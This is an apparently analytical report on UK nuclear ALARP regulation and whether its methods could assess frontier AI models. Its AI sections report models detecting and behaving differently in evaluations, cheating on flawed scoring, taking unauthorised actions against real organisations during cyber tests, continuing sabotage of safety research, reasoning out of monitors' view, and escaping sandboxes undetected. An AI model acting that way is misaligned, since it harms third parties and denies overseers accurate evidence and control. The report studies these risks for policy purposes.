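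ONR's radiation targets are the clearest example of a ratchet. The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year, but ONR's objective for normal operation is much lower. ONR derives it from HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of one death in a million a year and the standard assumption that each sievert adds a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer:

**Objective = 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year**

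The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR acknowledges in its principles that when its predecessor lowered its dose objectives in 2006, average doses in the industry had fallen but estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. The comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence than this, because no business exposes its neighbours to natural radiation for profit. Defenders of the objectives say the objectives only show inspectors where to stop. Fingleton replies that both sides treat them as goals.

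The Taskforce also collected examples of particular demands.

| Project | What happened | Cost or saving reported |
|---|---|---|
| UK ABWR fuel pool | Some inspectors challenged a standard design by citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design. | Significant time and money, with no figure |
| UK ABWR ventilation | The designer added filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. | "Expensive", with no figure |
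| Hinkley Point C | The British EPR gained its hard-wired backup, with 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor and two more floors in the buildings that house them. | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| Atomic Weapons Establishment | The operator argued successfully for more proportionate earthquake protection in a new building. | Saved about £94 million and nine months |

A rough calculation supports Fingleton on the filters. One ten-thousandth of the public dose limit adds about a 1 in 200 million chance of fatal cancer. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 for preventing a death, removing that dose is worth about a penny per person per year. Even if the filters spared 10,000 people that dose for 60 years, the designer would have had to spend only about £68,000 at a disproportion factor of 10.

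The backup at Hinkley Point C is harder to judge, because nobody knew the chance of both computer systems failing together and so nobody could calculate how much the backup would reduce the risk. Suppose that it cost £300 million and, to use an invented figure, removed a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a severe accident for 60 years. On average, it would prevent 0.0006 accidents. With a factor of 10, the law would require the backup if such an accident did at least £50 billion of harm, which is plausible for a large release of radioactive material.

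The Taskforce did not publish the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Outsiders therefore cannot check the costs or hear the inspectors' side. They also cannot tell from a collection of excessive demands how often inspectors make them.

### Recommendations and the government's response

The Taskforce recommended that the government, not the regulator, define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry. ONR would then treat a broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. This would give dutyholders the stopping point they now lack, but a developer of a new technology would still have to show that its risk was that low.

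The Taskforce also proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate", which would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk and the cost. The test would also consider whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The law firm Burges Salmon says this test is the same in substance as one it submitted to the Taskforce. Other recommendations included shorter safety cases, wider use of cost-benefit analysis and a commission to settle disputes between regulators.

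The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), but was more cautious about the details. It promised to define gross disproportion in legislation without reducing protection for workers or the public. It asked an expert panel to consider whether ONR should treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP, and ruled out changes to HSE's risk bands, the legal dose limits and the assumption that risk is proportional to dose.

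The panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress had found some clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late and significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The government still planned to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027, according to Bradstock (2026) in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*.

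### The case that they may ask too little

An organisation may also make its decision first and write the safety case to justify it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

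Fingleton cites the same review as a warning against complex safety cases. Haddon-Cave's findings support that concern, but a shorter document based on the same assumption would have been no better. The length of a safety case doesn't reliably show whether its writers were willing to find a reason to change the design.

A new technology has no long record to make people complacent, but investors and ministers may already have committed themselves to it, as the government did with the Xe-100. Each public commitment makes it harder for ONR to refuse.

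Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex criticise the reforms more broadly in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argue that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence, play down safety risks and deny trade-offs. They also suggest that ministers want to sustain the industrial base for nuclear submarines. Their argument is a reason to distrust the government's motives, but it does not show that any particular safety case was inadequate. The industry's critics also lacked the support of at least one union, Prospect, whose *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025) urged action on the Taskforce's report.

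nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) reports that ONR's chief nuclear inspector judged the sector safe but its performance variable. He identified industrial safety shortfalls at Sellafield and kept the Hartlepool and Dounreay sites under increased attention. These problems concern existing sites, so they are limited evidence about new designs. But they show that an industry can write overcautious safety cases and still fall short in its daily work.

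Averaging a short period of high risk over a longer time can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a plant runs for one month at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year. The risk for that month is 1 in 12,000, but if the operator spreads it over ten years, it becomes 1 in 120,000 a year. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) tells inspectors not to accept a case that relies solely on such averaging. Inspectors should also be wary of an operator that keeps extending a supposedly temporary period of higher risk.

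### What the regulators changed

In November 2025, the government, regulators and industry agreed principles for applying ALARP and "best available techniques", the corresponding standard for protecting the environment. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) contains one overarching principle and nine supporting ones, and introduces no new requirements. ONR also set up a Regulatory Policy Team to review its main policies. The team runs workshops for inspectors and companies to clear up misunderstandings about relevant good practice, according to Nuclear Engineering International. ONR has since published a separate policy on the subject, according to Wangmo's article.

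The draft safety assessment principles would make the largest changes to ONR's guidance. ONR consulted on them from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). Until ONR adopts them, the 2014 edition applies.

| Document | Proportion | Novelty | Relevant good practice |
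|---|---|---|---|
| ONR's 2024 framework | Analysis should be fit for purpose, and need not always be detailed or numerical. | Novel activities may need attention even at a low estimated risk. | It is the starting point for an ALARP case, and ONR's engineering principles represent its view of it. |
| UK government's 2025 principles | Effort should match the risk, and a rough estimate may be enough. | Good practice may be only the start of more detailed work. | It may come from other industries or countries, and dutyholders may choose an alternative. |
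| ONR's 2026 draft | An overall balance of safety matters more than rigidly satisfying every principle. | If knowledge of the risk is uncertain, the hazard should determine how rigorous the case must be. | Most of ONR's principles are only "a source of potential good practice". |

The 2025 principles come close to giving a rule for when to stop gathering evidence. They say that difficulty in measuring a risk, or in distinguishing it from the risks of everyday life, should help the parties decide when "enough evidence is enough". This works for a well-understood hazard, such as a tiny dose of radiation. But the risk from a new technology may be difficult to measure because nobody has the data. An operator that applied the rule there would be treating a lack of data as reassurance, contrary to HSE's guidance on precaution.

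Under the principles, both sides should also keep to earlier decisions unless circumstances change. This protects developers from inspectors who reopen settled questions. But developers of new technologies make their first decisions when they know least, so they should count a surprising test result as a change of circumstances. The principles allow this because they include new information as a reason to revise a decision.

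The 2026 draft deals with the ratchet by renaming the old objectives "regulatory focus levels". Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements when the risk is below these levels, and nobody should treat the levels as targets. For accidents that could kill 100 or more people, the level is one in 10 million a year. The exemption depends on a credible risk estimate, so it offers little to a developer that cannot reliably estimate such rare events.

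Under the draft, dutyholders should also consider whether their combined assumptions are too cautious. If an analyst doubles each of five uncertain quantities to be safe and then multiplies them, the result is 32 times the best estimate, which could make an unnecessary measure look essential. Removing the caution is safe only if the best estimates are sound, and for a new technology they may all be too low for the same reason, such as an unnoticed physical effect.

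### Who bears the cost of delay

ALARP counts only the risk and sacrifice arising from the dutyholder's own business. A developer may include the cost of its own delay, but not the higher electricity bills that customers pay while they wait. ONR recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, and many nuclear contractors receive their expenses plus a profit margin. As a result, neither the inspector who asks for another study nor the contractor who does it has a strong financial reason to stop.

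The £94 million saving at the Atomic Weapons Establishment is the best evidence that firmer resistance from dutyholders can help, since the regulator accepted the operator's argument under the existing law. It is less clear how much delay regulators cause overall. Fingleton also blames slow government decisions and weak commercial incentives, and the AP1000 assessment took ten years partly because Westinghouse suspended it.

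Delay can also be dangerous. ONR accepts that a modest improvement made quickly may be safer overall than a larger one that takes years. This argument is strong for an ageing waste store, where the hazard remains until someone deals with it. It is much weaker for an unbuilt reactor, which exposes no neighbours to radiation during the delay.

### Whether the technology's benefits may count

Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could produce 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If this replaced electricity from gas plants, which emit 400,000 tonnes of carbon per terawatt-hour, the reactor would prevent 4.8 million tonnes of emissions a year. Burning less gas would also improve public health. An inspector who delays the reactor to remove a tiny risk may therefore do more harm than good.

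ONR currently does not consider government policy or risks at other sites when judging whether a risk is ALARP, but it may do so when deciding how to respond to a shortfall. The UK government plans to legislate so that ONR can also take account of economic growth, the climate and national security. Environmental regulators already have more freedom, because the test of best available techniques includes wider social and economic factors.

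HSE's limits already allow for benefits to some extent, since society tolerates a risk only in return for some benefit. Reducing the required precautions because of the same benefits could therefore count them twice. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. These are good reasons for Parliament or ministers to decide how much a technology is worth, as HSE's guidance suggests, and for inspectors to judge its safety separately.

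The size of the benefit also depends on the alternative. Stirling and Johnstone object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster options. If wind farms would have replaced the gas plants anyway, the reactor would prevent far less than 4.8 million tonnes. Comparing hydrogen heating only with natural gas has the same weakness.

### Whether foreign approval can replace good practice

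The Taskforce wants ONR to rely by default on approvals by trusted foreign regulators and to concentrate on matters specific to Britain or the site. It aims for a decision on each design within two years. The fuel pool dispute supports this proposal, because the ABWR's designer could point to international experience with the same arrangement, and ONR eventually accepted it.

The French regulator accepted the EPR design at Flamanville without the hard-wired backup that ONR wanted. Fingleton treats the difference as a cost of British rules. But the French may equally have accepted a weaker case, and neither country has enough operating experience to settle the question. Approvals also establish different things, because American regulators mainly check a design against rules, while ONR asks whether the developer could reasonably have done more. ONR can reuse an American test of a steel wall,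 but it must still decide whether a stronger wall would have been worth the money.

Relying on other countries' approvals is riskiest when the technology is new everywhere. Regulators who examine a design independently may notice what others missed, but if they all rely on the first approval, the later ones add no evidence. Aviation regulators in many countries had largely relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 Max 8 before its two fatal crashes. Joint reviews, such as the American, Canadian and British work on the BWRX-300, can avoid some duplication while still letting each regulator question the evidence.

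## Whether frontier AI resembles these cases

ONR accepted reactors whose software had no measurable failure rate. HSE reached conclusions about carbon dioxide pipelines and hydrogen in homes before Britain had either. If regulators could judge these technologies without established good practice, they could presumably judge frontier AI the same way.

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run a training program that adjusts the weights until the network responds usefully, rather than choosing them themselves. Customers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent could do harm because somebody asks it to, for instance to break into a hospital's network, or because it pursues an innocent task in a way nobody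 wanted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for both problems, often before release.

The argument is an analogy, so it depends on whether frontier AI shares the features that made the earlier judgements possible. It needs six premises:

1. People understand how harm arises well enough to model it.
2. Tests represent real use.
3. Long records exist for a reference hazard, or for the system that the new technology replaces.
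4. The technology stays the same while people gather evidence about it.
5. Analysts can put a limit on the worst case and a cost on the precautions.
6. Somebody independent can withhold permission.

The earlier technologies did not satisfy all six in full, so one weakness is not enough to defeat the comparison.

### Understanding how harm arises

Engineers can trace the harm from a carbon dioxide pipeline step by step, from the crack in the steel to the concentration of gas in a village. Nobody can yet trace harm this way through a frontier model, even though its developer can inspect every weight. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely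 to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe one obstacle to finding the cause of a fault in a network. A single neuron takes part in several unrelated calculations. Researchers can separate these mathematically into distinct concepts and work out how strongly each concept affects the others. But the network passes all its concepts through a much smaller number of channels, which creates connections that do nothing useful. Two concepts that never occur together in the data may therefore appear strongly linked, and an engineer could spend a long time investigating a connection that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Turner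 and colleagues studied a one-layer network, which is far simpler than any commercial model.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text without understanding the weights, but this method is becoming less dependable. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the best result was about 6 minutes. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded from interviews with 25 experts that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it already uses them in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does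 not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Reactor software is the best counterexample, because ONR could not judge it from physics either but still found a way, partly through independent checks. However, the independent team could compare the program with a written specification, line by line if necessary. The developer of a frontier model writes the training program, not the behaviour that results, and has no full specification to compare with the weights. An independent team can repeat the developer's tests and inspect its methods, but it cannot make that comparison, which is the most thorough part of the check ONR expects for software.

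A regulator may also be able to manage without understanding how the model works internally. As with the toxic tank, an analyst could assume the failure and study what follows. For example, the analyst could assume that an agent tries to break into a company's systems, then ask which accounts it could reach and how soon staff would notice. Security engineers understand these matters well. The first premise therefore holds for many consequences of bad behaviour but not for its causes, and it is weakest for kinds of behaviour that nobody has thought to consider.

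### Whether tests represent real use

The tests on samples of the AP1000's walls were informative because concrete does not behave differently in a laboratory, whereas a frontier model may behave differently when it is tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a statement that the evaluator was reading it.

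A model that can detect tests could undermine the statistical testing that ONR recommends for software, where a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 successful tests. Suppose that a model detects 96 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 4 per cent, or 1,840 tests, would provide any information about its behaviour in real use, and they would support a claim of only about one failure in 400 demands, which is 25 times weaker. If the model detected every test, no number of successes would support any claim.

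That is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema 2026) discusses a measurement that comes closer to showing whether suspicion affects behaviour. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during its safety audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, so readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

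*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Explaining the test's purpose did make a difference, but the direction depended on whether the explanation was correct. A model may therefore fail because it has misunderstood the test.

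This is the best evidence that test awareness does not always hide dangerous behaviour, but the premise still fails because the tests gave the wrong success rate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the error went in the opposite direction. The experiment gave two Anthropic models a tempting way to cheat, both with and without a line stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour.

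| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model also cheated much less than its rivals across a set of similar traps. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, it exploited the flaws. A developer that looked only at the traps would have concluded that the cheating had almost disappeared. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative, so the percentages matter less than the contrast between the two models.

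In a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real.

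That advice is sound, and it means that a failed test is more informative to a regulator than a passed one. A failure establishes that the model can behave badly in at least some conditions, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it should not be used to estimate how often. A pass does not establish that the model would behave as well in other conditions. AISI interprets its own passes this way. In one set of tests, it placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research to see whether they would continue. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI cautions that such results are hard to interpret because of test awareness and the limited range of behaviour covered.

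Tests of ability are more dependable, since a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. Evaluators still have to check how it succeeded, because a model that exploits a flaw in the exercise may not have the skill the exercise was meant to measure. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes relying less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. Observing real use avoids or at least reduces the problem of test awareness, but like the hydrogen trial in Fife, it can provide little evidence about very rare accidents. The second premise holds for claims about what a model can do, but not for the claim that it will almost never misbehave.

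### Finding records to borrow

Wilday and colleagues could compare carbon dioxide with natural gas because the gas industry had counted its leaks for decades. Some of the harms that AI might cause also have long records. Earlier cyberattacks, for example, provide a reference hazard for attacks that use AI. Criminals attacked computer networks well before frontier models existed, and security companies, insurers and the police know a good deal about how attackers get in and what the damage costs.

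Records of AI accidents are much sparser. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The fourth was in transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

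Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although it covers almost the same incidents, because most of the added transcripts came from situations where an intrusion was unlikely or impossible. Pipeline engineers avoid this problem by counting failures per kilometre per year. AI developers have no agreed unit of exposure, so a company can make its incident rate look better by searching more harmless transcripts. All four incidents also occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one repeated fault than to four independent failures.

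Hydrogen's second advantage was that it would replace a fuel with a known death rate. An AI agent that writes software might similarly replace a programmer, and an employer could compare their mistakes. A comparative standard does not work for cyberattacks, because the human attackers will remain. AI adds to their number or makes them more productive, so its risk is added to the existing risk instead of replacing it.

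The borrowed records may also be misleading about scale, because they reflect a shortage of skilled human attackers that may no longer apply. In AISI's hardest simulated attack, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing to take over a company network. At that price, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts, which could all run at once. Denbury's modelling for Satartia was wrong in a comparable way. The company knew what carbon dioxide does to people but not how far the cloud would travel.

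No older industry has records of a machine that misleads the people testing it. Employee fraud is perhaps the nearest parallel, but a developer may run thousands of copies of a model with the same defect, whereas an employee is only one person. The third premise therefore holds for particular harms, especially cyberattacks, but fails for a general-purpose model as a whole.

### Whether the technology stays fixed

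A reactor developer can freeze its design for GDA, and the physics of the plant does not change during the roughly four years the assessment takes.

AISI's recent results show how different the position is for AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

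| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that it would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions were favourable because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore do not show how often the public version could break into a defended company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the change came within one generation. AISI had spent five months on the simulation, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer.

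AISI also estimates how quickly models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing, measured by the length of task they can complete reliably. The Decoder reports that AISI put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. If a review takes *T* months and ability doubles every *d* months, the newest models at the end of the review will have improved by a factor of:

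**Growth during the review = 2^(T/d)**

| Length of review | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 years, the Taskforce's target for a reactor | 8 times | 34 times |
| 4 years, the three steps of GDA | 64 times | About 1,200 times |

The last row is not a reliable forecast, because AISI does not know whether the recent jump is a new trend or a single event. Even the first row poses a problem for a regulator, because a 30 per cent improvement may be enough to turn consistent failure into consistent success.

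A model's weights stay the same after training unless the developer changes them, so a regulator could assess one version and treat the next as a modification, as ONR does with changes to an existing plant. In one respect a model is easier to keep unchanged than a reactor, because it does not corrode. But developers often change the weights without changing the name. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that about a month after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, a newer version of it completed a simulation that no model had solved before. Anyone relying on evidence about the first version would have underestimated what the newer one could do.

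The other difficulty is the short time for testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it later the same month. Four days are enough to run a prepared exercise but not to investigate a surprising result. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes authorising a model repeatedly instead of once, which would at least keep the evidence current. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that OpenAI itself doubts the industry has solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. The fourth premise can therefore hold for a single version if the developer keeps it unchanged and waits for the assessment. It fails for frontier AI as a class, because evidence about one generation has been a poor guide to the next.

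### Limiting the worst case and costing the precautions

The frequency of an accident at the hypothetical toxic tank was uncertain, but the number of deaths depended on how many people lived nearby. No such local population limits how many people a frontier model could harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an unusually detailed argument about the company's models and gives its conclusions in words. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, as "low". It considers severe, undetected misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally to be "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

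Suppose that a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk for one year. With HSE's value for preventing a death and a disproportion factor of 10, the most that the developer would have to spend is:

**Maximum cost = accidents a year × deaths per accident × 0.1 × £2,264,000 × 10**

The ceiling is £226 if "very unlikely" means one catastrophe in a million years and a catastrophe kills 100 people, and £226 million if it means one in 10,000 years and a catastrophe kills a million. Both pairs of figures are invented, but both fit the wording. The resulting ceilings differ by a factor of a million, compared with 500 for the toxic tank, so the calculation cannot help anyone decide whether to buy the precaution.

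Regulators have accepted qualitative arguments before, and under HSE's guidance on precaution, credible scenarios can replace probabilities. But experts disagree about which AI scenarios are credible. Some think the worst case is a costly series of cyberattacks, and others think it is the loss of human control over AI. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own argument, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, a scenario based on one model may omit the worst harm the next could cause.

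A developer could try to limit the worst case, instead of predicting it, by confining the model. A sandbox restricts what an agent can reach, much as the second wall around the tank would restrict a leak. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. 凤凰网科技 notes that the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps. Stronger confinement therefore works better, but a developer that relies on a sandbox has to show that it will hold against the particular model inside.

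The costs of precautions are easier to establish than the benefits. A developer knows what it pays for monitoring and how a month's delay affects its revenue. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. By the start of October, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and could then resume most of its work. Anybody could estimate the cost of the delay and the staff time. The precautions also looked reasonable without a calculation, and under HSE's approach a dutyholder should adopt such measures when the uncertainty is large.

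So only half of the fifth premise holds. A developer can estimate what its precautions cost, but nobody has a defensible upper limit for the harm from a general-purpose model that can act on the open internet. The premise is more plausible for a model with a narrow task and no outside connections, because the worst case then depends mostly on the task.

### Who can withhold permission

ONR can refuse a site licence however much money a company has already spent, which gives reactor developers a reason to answer its questions.

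Britain has no equivalent for AI. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the page for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It is independent of the developers, but it tests their models by agreement and has no power to stop a release. No British statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The nearest existing power may be section 22 of the 1974 Act, which lets an HSE inspector prohibit a business activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury. Parliament wrote it with dangerous workplaces in mind. It would be hard to apply to a model that an American company trains and runs abroad, and an inspector would have to explain how the model might injure someone.

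The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model for evaluation, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission has to find a problem before it can act, whereas ONR can withhold permission until the applicant has convinced it.

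In the United States, Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to block the release of an AI model, although several members have proposed doing so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can fine developers that break these rules, but they do not need its permission to release a model.

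A power to control releases might also come too late. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that it intends only for internal use. If such a model escaped its developer's control or weakened its security, the harm could begin without any release. The European rules largely concern models that a company places on the market, so they offer less protection against such harm. A reactor licence, by contrast, covers the plant from construction onwards, whether or not it sells electricity.

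The hydrogen trial is the strongest precedent on the other side, because HSE reviewed SGN's evidence and wrote a letter of assistance even though it had no power to approve the trial. AISI could write similar letters about AI models without any change in the law.

But SGN had good reasons to wait for its letter. It is a regulated monopoly that depends on Ofgem and the government, and HSE could have taken enforcement action against an unsafe trial in Fife. An AI developer that ignored an unfavourable letter from AISI would risk embarrassment and perhaps some customers. The government might be able to attach safety conditions to its own AI contracts, as it did to the first carbon capture competition. For now, the sixth premise fails in Britain and the United States. It holds only partly in the European Union, where the Commission can remove a model from the market but cannot block its release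 until the developer has made its case.

### Gaps that nothing else makes up for

The table compares the four technologies on each premise. The three older ones have gaps as well.

| Premise | New reactors | Carbon dioxide pipelines | Hydrogen in homes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm understood | Yes, apart from software faults | Yes, though early models were weak | Yes | Consequences often, causes rarely |
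| Tests represent use | Mostly | Partly, because terrain varies | Yes for leaks, less for people | For ability, not for good behaviour |
| Records to borrow | Other water-cooled reactors | Natural gas pipelines | Natural gas in homes | For some harms |
| Technology stays fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within one version |
| Worst case and costs | Roughly known | Partly known | Roughly known | Costs only |
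| Independent permission | Yes | No licence, but enforceable duties | No licence, but enforceable duties | Partly in the EU, not in Britain or the US |

The older technologies had a way to make up for each gap. The EPR's designers could add a backup that used no software, researchers could improve their models of carbon dioxide with larger tests, and the hydrogen analysts could draw on long experience of gas explosions in houses.

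For frontier AI, the usual remedy for one gap tends to depend on something else that is missing. A developer that cannot explain how its model works internally has to rely on tests. If the model may behave differently in tests, the developer needs experience of real use, but by the time it has enough, it has usually replaced the model. It could instead limit the consequences, but it would then need to know how bad they could be. A regulator that is still unconvinced should be able to refuse permission, but in most places it can't.

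Regulators' success with reactors, pipelines and hydrogen is therefore not a good reason to expect that they can judge frontier AI models in general, although they may be able to. A single version of a model resembles those technologies much more closely if it works inside a restricted system and its main danger is a familiar one, such as a cyberattack. The existing records are then relevant, the version can stay fixed during an assessment, and the restrictions give an analyst some basis for putting a limit on how bad the worst case could be. A developer would still need to show that the restrictions work, and somebody would still need the power to refuse approval.

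## What an ALARP demonstration for a frontier AI model could contain

The 1974 Act applies to any technology an employer uses, so some AI is already subject to ALARP. When a business's use of AI affects health and safety at work, HSE expects the business to assess the risk, including from cyberattacks, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE leaves the business to decide what evidence would show that it has done enough, but plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 and is helping to develop international standards. It wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel" and businesses manage it like any other. HSE (2026) has also invited engineers to describe how they use AI in safety decisions, as part of AISI-funded research.

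In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said that section 6 of the Act, which places duties on designers and suppliers of articles for use at work, applies to AI and machine-learning software. The supplier must do whatever testing is necessary to ensure that the product is safe, and must devise the tests itself. This duty suits a program sold to inspect welds better than a general-purpose model that people use both at work and at home. If the duty applied to a frontier model, the developer would have to justify every precaution it left out.

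### What ONR asks of AI at nuclear sites

ONR has tested the ALARP argument on specific uses of AI in "regulatory sandboxes", where regulators and companies work through a proposal before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first sandbox, held in 2023. It covered AI that uses plant data to help judge whether structures are sound, and AI that controls a robot inside a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. The regulators found little relevant good practice and said AI's reliability was hard to substantiate. They wanted dutyholders to compare AI with traditional technology and to introduce it in phases.

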